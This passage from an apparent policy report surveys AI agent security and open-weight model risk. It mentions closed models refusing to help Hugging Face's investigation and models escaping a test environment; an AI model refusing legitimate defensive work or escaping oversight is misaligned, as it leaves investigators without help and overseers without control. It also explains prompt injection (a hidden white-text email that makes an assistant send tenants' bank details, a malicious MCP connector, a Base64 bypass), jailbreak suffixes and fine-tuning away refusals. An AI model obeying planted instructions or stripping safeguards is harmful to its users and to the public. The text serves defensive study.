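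By late 2026 NIST had produced advice and drafts, but no finished agent standard. It followed the August blog post with a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The identity demonstration was still only planned, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre responsible, was still asking for comments on whether a demonstration was the right approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use where they previously wrote "AI".)

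The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside a business and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. This is a sensible place to start, because a business can control its own agents. But a common standard would help most when a company has to deal with an unfamiliar outside agent, as in the A2A example.

### Incident reports

The Hugging Face intrusion also showed how slowly information can travel between organisations. Four days passed between OpenAI's first enquiry and the discovery that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If they had exchanged reports in a common format, with times, network addresses and affected credentials in set fields, software could have looked for a match immediately.

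In October 2026 NIST and two other US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), they define a "control incident" as one where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The July intrusion appears to fit this definition. The definition excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source", so it does not cover an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions. The agencies also define near-misses and recommend telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

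Agreed definitions allow organisations to count the same kinds of event. Organisations also need to agree on what a report contains before they can exchange reports automatically. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes 29 reporting criteria. But shared definitions and criteria don't give a company much reason to report a failure that could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

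### Content labels

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the main standard for recording where a piece of media came from. A program that creates an image can attach a statement naming the tool that made it and a digital fingerprint of the image. The program's owner signs both cryptographically. Any platform with compatible software can then check the signature and see whether the image has changed since. When someone edits the image, software that supports the standard can add a new signed entry to the image's history.

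The signature shows who vouched for the statement but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the label, and some platforms remove it when a user uploads a picture. A missing label is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or a machine made the image.

When a model runs on a private machine, the user controls whether its output is labelled. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark after generating each image, so a user could disable it by deleting a line of code. Developers can instead train a model to watermark everything it produces, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove this too, by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. They warn that unlabelled output makes large disinformation campaigns cheaper and harder to trace.

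Content labels are more useful for confirming where material came from when its maker wants people to know. A newspaper can sign its photographs under the same standard, and readers can check them even if forgers don't label their fakes.

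## How connecting AI systems creates security risks

Connecting an agent to a company's mail or accounts also gives outsiders a way to influence the agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. When an assistant summarises an email, the model processes the user's request and the email as one sequence, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which text it should obey. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material, which usually works, but anyone who can put text in front of an agent still has some chance of directing it. If the agent can read email and browse the web, that includes everyone who knows the user's address or can publish a web page.

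### Routes of attack

Models misread instructions and invent facts even without outside interference. The security blog Educated Guesswork treats prompt injection as a separate problem. It arises when a model processes material from people the user has no reason to trust, who can then choose which mistake the model makes.

The attacker usually has no access to the user's accounts, but the agent does. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. If planted text led an assistant to request a company's invoices through MCP, the accounting server would accept the assistant's token and return them. The server's log would show a permitted request from an employee's assistant.

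An attacker can also supply the connector. Since the model reads each tool's description, the author of a currency converter could add a note there telling the model to include the user's recent messages in every request. The author can also add malicious instructions or code later, because a connector's code and descriptions can change after the user has approved it. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that this had happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark but was not made by Postmark. Early versions worked as advertised, but then the author added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

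Connected products often share components, so one flaw can affect many of them. Mcp-remote is a small free program that links assistants on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed that a malicious server could exploit a flaw in it to run commands on the user's machine. By then people had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times.

### An assistant with three permissions

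Suppose a landlord has an AI assistant that can read her mail and files and send messages. A stranger sends her an enquiry about a flat. The stranger has added instructions below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, for the assistant to find the tenants' bank details and email them to a certain address.

The next morning the landlord asks for a summary of her new mail. The model reads the enquiry and mistakes the hidden paragraph for part of the task. It searches her files, finds the bank details and sends them. The stranger has not had to guess a password or break any software. The model then writes the summary she asked for, which may not mention what it did.

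Removing the assistant's permission to send messages would keep the bank details with the landlord, even if the assistant still obeyed the hidden paragraph and opened the file. She could let it write drafts and send them herself, or let it send messages only to addresses she has approved.

Removing either of the other permissions would work less well. If the assistant couldn't read files, the stranger could ask for something from her mailbox instead, such as a password reset link. If it couldn't read mail, it couldn't do the job she wanted, and someone could still plant instructions in a document they shared with her.

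"Sending" includes any way information can leave. An assistant that can open web pages can put the bank details into the address of a page the stranger controls, and one that manages a calendar can put them in an invitation. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but planted text could still make the assistant give the landlord a false summary.

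### How often attacks succeed

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measures this with a private test called HijackEval. An agent works in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hides an attack in one of them and checks whether the agent carries out the malicious task, in part or in full.

In September 2025 CAISI reported results for open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of these models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

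A newer open-weight model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 31 attacks publicly available online, with four malicious tasks and three hiding places. In a trial round, testers picked the most effective attack for each model and situation, as a real attacker might, and then measured how often it worked on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model, so the ranking is rough at best.

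The closed models were harder to hijack than the open ones in CAISI's tests, but this may partly reflect safeguards added outside the models. CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with the developers' safeguards switched on, and ran the open models on its own servers. A company using an open model could add similar safeguards itself. Users have good reason to keep them on because they are the victims when an agent is hijacked, whereas someone who wants help with a crime would want them off.

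A defence that stops every known attack can still fail against attacks designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

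Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because planting text takes so little effort that attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Repairs to the protocols

Supporters of interoperability mostly accept that these attacks work, and argue for securing the connections instead of removing them. Some of their proposals are already in the protocols.

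The June 2025 version of MCP tightened the rules on authorisation. An application has to specify which server a token is for, and a server has to reject tokens issued for any other server. A malicious connector therefore can't use the token it receives to access the user's accounting system. However, authorisation itself remained optional in that version.

Cryptographic signatures, which content labels already use, can also show who published a connector or an agent. Agent2Agent allows a company to sign its agent card but does not require it. A signature would not have stopped the harmful version of postmark-mcp, because the package's own developer published it. An application could have caught the change by recording a fingerprint of the version the user approved and asking for approval again when the fingerprint no longer matched.

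MCP's maintainers opened a preview of a public registry of connectors in September 2025. Publishers must prove they control the account or web domain in a connector's name, which makes it harder to pose as a company like Postmark. The maintainers leave it to others to check connectors for malicious code.

These measures help against false or altered connectors, but they would not have protected the landlord, because her mail connector was genuine and her assistant had a valid token. She needed narrower permissions, which the protocols allow but leave each operator to set.

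### Rival assistants on Android

Regulators have also had to decide how much access an outside assistant should get. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the features of its Android phone software. On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and Google's assistant, Gemini, could do things on those phones that its rivals could not.

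The European Commission adopted a decision on 16 July that requires Google to open 11 features, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, let it read data that other apps store on the phone, and have it operate those apps in a background window by imitating a person's taps. Rival assistants will also be able to work with Gmail, Drive and Google's messaging app. An assistant with all of this access would have the same three permissions as the landlord's assistant. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply, and a year longer to let several voice-activated assistants run at the same time.

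Google replied in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's features safely because phone makers help to vet them. It argued that the decision would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that vetting. Apple (2026), which faces similar obligations for its own phones, had raised related concerns about the draft measures in May, including accidental recording by voice-activated assistants.

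The Commission answered that users decide which assistants to install and what each may access, that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and that Google may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its system. For five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps and access to their data, Google may also require an assistant to pass a privacy and security certification. Google must decide on each application within four weeks.

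Certification is a form of vetting, so Google's objection is partly out of date. The objection is stronger for features outside the scheme. Continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen is not among the five restricted features, and for this access the European Commission relies on the same user consent rules that apply to Google. Consent is a weak defence against prompt injection, because a user who trusts an assistant has not agreed to whatever an attacker might make it do.

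Others think the Commission gave Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the April draft had no certification scheme, and that Google will now certify its own competitors or approve the bodies that do. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm. Some criteria are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission held that a platform cannot exclude others merely because it does not trust them, since nobody else can verify its trust.

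Google has appealed to the EU's General Court against the decision and a separate order to share search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (September 2026).

### Amazon and Perplexity

In the United States, a similar dispute went to court without a regulator's involvement. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to click. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise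 and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

In a letter to Perplexity shortly before the suit, Amazon (2025) argued that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, that hiding the agent's identity interfered with Amazon's security, and that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping on its site worse.

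Evidence supported the complaint about prompt injection. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes several serious flaws that researchers at Brave and LayerX found in Comet between August and October 2025. Attackers could use planted text to steal login details and private data. One attack got past Perplexity's protections by having the assistant rewrite the data in Base64, a common encoding that makes text unrecognisable at a glance.

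The courts, however, mostly considered whether Perplexity had broken laws against hacking. A district court thought it probably had, and on 9 March 2026 ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused that order and on 4 August cancelled it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges reasoned that because Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They limited the ruling to the hacking laws and left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users.

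Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. This is sound legal advice, but it doesn't necessarily make agents safer. An agent inside the user's own browser may be able to reach every account the user has signed in to, so a successful injection could do more damage there than in a separate browser with access to one shop.

The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about how its servers behave. Amazon has also blocked Meta's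 assistant, Muse, saying that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

### Security objections and market position

Rival agents could harm both Amazon's and Google's commercial interests. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. A commercial motive doesn't make a company's security objections wrong, so each objection needs to be judged separately.

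| Objection | Does it hold as a security objection? | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text can hijack a shopping agent (Amazon) | Yes; researchers did this to Comet | The same hijacking test on Comet and on Amazon's own assistant |
| The agent conceals that it is an agent (Amazon) | Yes; a site cannot apply special checks to traffic it cannot recognise | Whether Amazon admits agents that do identify themselves |
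| The agent collects or stores customers' credentials (Amazon) | Only if true; Perplexity and Meta dispute it | An outside inspection of what the agent stores and transmits |
| Agents bypass Amazon's personalised pages (Amazon) | No; this is about sales and convenience | None needed |
| Outside assistants would get powerful permissions without vetting (Google) | Partly; certification covers five features | Whether Gemini passes the same checks |

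A company's treatment of its own assistant is the best evidence of whether security justifies excluding rivals. Google's Gemini also reads emails from strangers and acts in other apps, so it is exposed to prompt injection. If Gemini resists attacks that hijack rival assistants, Google has a good reason to keep those assistants out until they improve. If Gemini fails at a similar rate, the danger comes from the permissions, and Google should limit them for every assistant, including its own. CAISI's method could provide this comparison if someone tests finished assistants with their safeguards on, as well as the models inside them.

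The case for blocking agents also depends on whether a narrower restriction would deal with the danger. Amazon could let identified agents search and compare products but require the customer to confirm each purchase. That would prevent unauthorised orders, though not theft of data from the account. Refusing every outside agent is harder to justify on security grounds, especially if Amazon's own agent is allowed to do the same things. Eric Goldman, a law professor, similarly argued in a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that site owners need the power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need.

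Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent deserves the same scrutiny. An identifier would have helped Amazon investigate fraud, but it would also have let Amazon block Comet completely, as it had said it would. Agents will have little reason to identify themselves unless sites commit to admitting those that meet published conditions. The Android decision is an attempt at something similar, requiring Google to publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. Rivals and the Commission will then be able to check whether the terms describe testable risks.

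## The case that open release weakens security

The case against open release starts from a difference in control: Google can suspend a certified assistant that turns out to be dangerous, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot suspend the copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He was worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

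The argument is several years older than that dispute. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set it out at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a few months after Meta released Llama 2. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, but they expected the risks of publishing some highly capable models in the near future to outweigh the benefits. They advised developers not to publish those models, "at least not initially".

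### No way to undo a release

A developer who regrets releasing a model can still do a little to limit the harm. AISI notes that halting downloads slows the model's spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can make the dangerous version obsolete sooner.

Being unable to fully recall an open model matters most when tests before release have missed something. Seger and colleagues point out that after a release, people use a model for tasks that nobody assessed, fine-tune it and connect it to other software. Their example is AutoGPT, a free program from 2023 that wrote follow-up prompts for GPT-4, so that the model could work through a longer task instead of answering a single prompt. Because GPT-4 was closed, OpenAI could have restricted it if the combination had proved dangerous, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have restricted their model.

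Withholding a harmless model is a less serious mistake than publishing a dangerous one, because the developer can still open the withheld model later. That is a good reason to wait when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

Irreversibility is a weaker reason to withhold a model permanently than to delay its release. Seger and colleagues thought that some models would become safe to publish as society's defences improved. AISI similarly describes the period before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. But while a model is withheld, researchers and defenders who need its weights have to do without them. Irreversibility is also no objection to publishing a model that could not do serious harm in anyone's hands.

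### Misuse out of sight

Suppose an extortion gang asks a closed model to help write malicious software. The requests pass through the developer's servers, where a filter may flag them. The developer can then close the account, look for others that behave similarly and adjust the filter to catch the next gang. If the gang runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer never receives the requests.

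Tse and colleagues add that developers of open models cannot trace a harmful use back to its source, which makes harm harder to prevent and to remedy. Developers also learn little about how often people misuse their models, so they have less evidence when deciding whether to publish the next one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

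How much this loss matters depends on how well closed developers monitor their own users. Amodei conceded in a footnote to his statement that Anthropic can often identify accounts used for distillation only after they have copied a great deal, partly because the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Someone who needs only a few dangerous answers would probably be harder to spot than an operation collecting answers in bulk. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use some closed developers' fine-tuning services to override a model's guardrails. Monitoring is still useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer will catch misuse.

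### Removing the safeguards

Seger and colleagues warn that attackers who have a model's weights can switch off its filters, fine-tune away its refusals, and also fine-tune it to teach it something dangerous. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples customers submit, but nobody inspects the examples people use to fine-tune an open model on their own computer.

Attackers can also use the weights to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

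Switching off a filter is trivial, whereas teaching a model a new dangerous skill requires suitable data, computing power and some expertise. Open release therefore gives attackers easier access to a model's existing skills than to skills they would have to add through training.

Some attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

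### One altered copy for everyone

Most people could not retrain a large model, but that does not necessarily limit the danger. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups by what they can do with it.

| Actor | What they can do with a published model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it with existing software and try published jailbreaks or other ready-made tricks |
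| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single powerful machine, using publicly available tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully, build agents around it and optimise the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Work on it with expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the original developer's |

Tse and colleagues argue that how these groups interact matters more than what any of them can do alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download a model that no longer refuses. Removing the safeguards is difficult, but it has to be done only once, and anyone with the skill can do it.

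People also share jailbreaks for closed models, but the developer of a closed model can find a jailbreak online and block it for all users at once, whereas an altered open model keeps working. A hosting site can take down an altered copy, but other sites may still offer it.

Tse and colleagues infer that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. An open release reaches all four groups and developers cannot exclude any of them, so they should consider what the most capable group could do with the model after modifying it.

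This argument may apply less to the largest models. In the same framework, Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill.

Renting computers lowers this barrier. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the processors to run it for about $4 an hour. In AISI's 2026 tests, one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. An altered copy would probably cost more to run, because users would have to rent machines or find someone willing to host it. Still, Seger and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only a few answers, such as one that identifies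 a serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

The argument about altered copies is therefore strongest for models that run on modest hardware. With the largest models, the danger comes mainly from organised groups for now, but it will spread to more people if equally capable models become smaller or computing becomes cheaper.

### Limits of the claim

Critics of this case sometimes overstate what its proponents claim. Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

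He worries less about open release than about the risk that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or to repress their own people. He thinks it makes no difference to that threat whether the weights are open, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that this may be correct as American policy, but is an argument about which state should have the technology, not about safety.

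The case also depends on how capable the models are. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme harms, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya judges the security argument sound in principle and thinks it will become much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking. The firm also doubts that keeping weights closed can do more than delay attackers, because it does little to stop those who can train or steal a model.

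Open release may make no difference to some dangers. Tse and colleagues left loss of control (an AI system escaping human oversight) out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they will add it if such evidence appears. Amodei mentions models with serious alignment problems alongside misuse, and such a model would certainly be harder to correct or withdraw if its weights were public. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the problem has occurred. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which models escaped their test environment, involved closed models.

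### The charge of self-interest

By July 2026 Anthropic was the world's most valuable startup and preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. When it declined to sign the open-weights letter, critics accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

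Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that this "has never been my goal".

 

The critics also object to the mandatory safety tests Amodei supports. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block models that fail, and a large company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. He answers in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Mishcon de Reya calls such exemptions the right structure, but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone.

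An exemption protects small developers but not the makers of the most capable open models. If a closed model did badly in a test, its developer might still make it acceptable by adding filters or restricting who can use it. An open developer can't rely on either, so the same test could block more open releases than closed ones. Anthropic could reply that this reflects a real difference in risk. But the other measures Amodei supports, tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, would also slow down some of Anthropic's strongest open-weight competitors, so the company stands to gain from its proposals even without a ban.

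Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but it doesn't show that the argument about security is wrong. Google and OpenAI have similar interests and signed the letter. AISI has no models to sell, and it gives much the same account of what developers lose when they publish weights. Z.ai has more reason than most to dispute that account, since it publishes open-weight models, yet in a framework it helped write, it accepts every step of the argument, from irreversibility to the altered copy.

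### Four disputed questions

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and much of the disagreement is indeed about facts. Four questions divide the two sides:

- Can developers build safeguards that survive when anyone can modify the weights?
- How much does one more open release add to what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools?
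- Do attackers or defenders gain more when both can use the same capable models?
- Are closed models secure enough against theft and misuse for keeping the weights private to make much difference?

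## Can safeguards survive in a model anyone can modify?

Users of an open-weight model can bypass any safeguard outside the model, so the developer has to build nearly all of the protection into the weights. Most developers rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests. The protection this training provides depends partly on how well it works before anyone modifies the model.

### Refusals in GLM-5.2

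CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

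CAISI got more varied results. It sent GLM-5.2 thirty hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

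These results are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request is worded. The thirty requests stated a malicious purpose and the ten tasks did not, so an attacker could get help by leaving the purpose out. Stricter refusals would also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help with its July investigation.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and left the refusal training intact. The next version may be even less protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released that version without meaningful safeguards.

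### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Refusal training, which comes afterwards and is much smaller, changes when the model answers but doesn't remove what it has learned. Researchers have repeatedly undone this training at little cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

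Losing the refusals matters more in a larger model because it knows more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answers by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The "safety gap" is the difference between this estimate for the model as shipped and the estimate after someone has removed its safeguards.

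Suppose a small and a large model each answer 5% of dangerous requests as shipped and 95% without safeguards. If the small one scores 40% on the knowledge questions, its gap is 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36. If the large one scores 80%, its gap is 0.72. Both refuse equally often, but removing the safeguards exposes twice as much dangerous capability in the large model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, which ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

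Those models are old, and a multiple-choice score is a crude measure of what someone could do with a model's help. But the reason for the pattern should apply to newer models too, unless their developers find a way to limit the knowledge the models contain or can relearn.

### Defences added after pretraining

Starting in 2024, several groups tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training by retraining a copy of the model to be harmful, measuring how well that worked, and adjusting the original so that the next attempt works less well. Ideally, the published model would then also resist real attacks.

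Inventors of these defences often reported that their methods withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems*, even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of text. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

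One likely reason is that each group trained its model against only a few kinds of attack, and an attacker can use others. Defences against prompt injection have the same weakness.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. One method trains the model to give every possible next word about the same probability when it processes text on the subject. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the internal values that dangerous material produces and is meant to leave those for ordinary text unchanged. A model treated in either way can appear to lack the knowledge when tested.

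The ignorance is usually superficial. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried the even-guessing method on a model with 800 million parameters. The method initially suppressed the chosen subjects, but a little further training reversed most of the effect. The model seems to have kept much of the knowledge but stopped expressing it.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of these defences, just as it can undo refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a model protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Its biological knowledge quickly returned.

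### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material at all. They compiled a list of technical terms associated with biological threats and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. Many were harmless, so a second version used a small language model to review flagged documents from the final stage of training and restore some of them. The review used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

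The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. To measure the missing knowledge, they used harmless questions about topics related to biological weapons. In one version, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

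The filtered models showed substantial resistance to being retrained on the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as defences added after pretraining had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

Filtering training data lasts longer than refusal training because the model never learned the knowledge. Someone can undo refusal training by changing only how the model uses what it knows, but to undo filtering they have to find good material on the subject and teach it to the model.

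Even so, the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

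An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read a text and reason about it, so an agent with a search tool could look up the missing information.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use text supplied to it. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining the model with supplying such text.

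O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long task where the hard part is understanding and applying many documents. However, a model that knows nothing about a field might be poor at finding the right documents, as novices are. According to *Open Technical Problems*, nobody appears to have tested this in large models.

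Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the models did not reliably resist attacks better, and some resisted certain attacks less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents. A model does not need specialist knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so a filter that removed it would also make the model less useful to defenders.

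OpenAI's experience suggests that how developers filter the data also matters. It filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced this way. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they performed about equally well on biology tests. Half of a large biology collection may be enough to learn from. Developers rarely publish how much data they remove or how they choose it, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another does not.

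O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the models still learned enough biology from the invented documents to guess better.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

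A filtered model is also less useful to people with a good reason to ask about the missing subject, such as vaccine researchers. The developer could train a second model for them, but that would cost about as much as the first. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the technology company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces both versions in one training run.

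A language model passes text through a series of layers. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, alongside a much larger core that handles everything else. If x is what enters the layer, the combined output of these parts is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Each training document has a subject label. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module process it together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. General text trains the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

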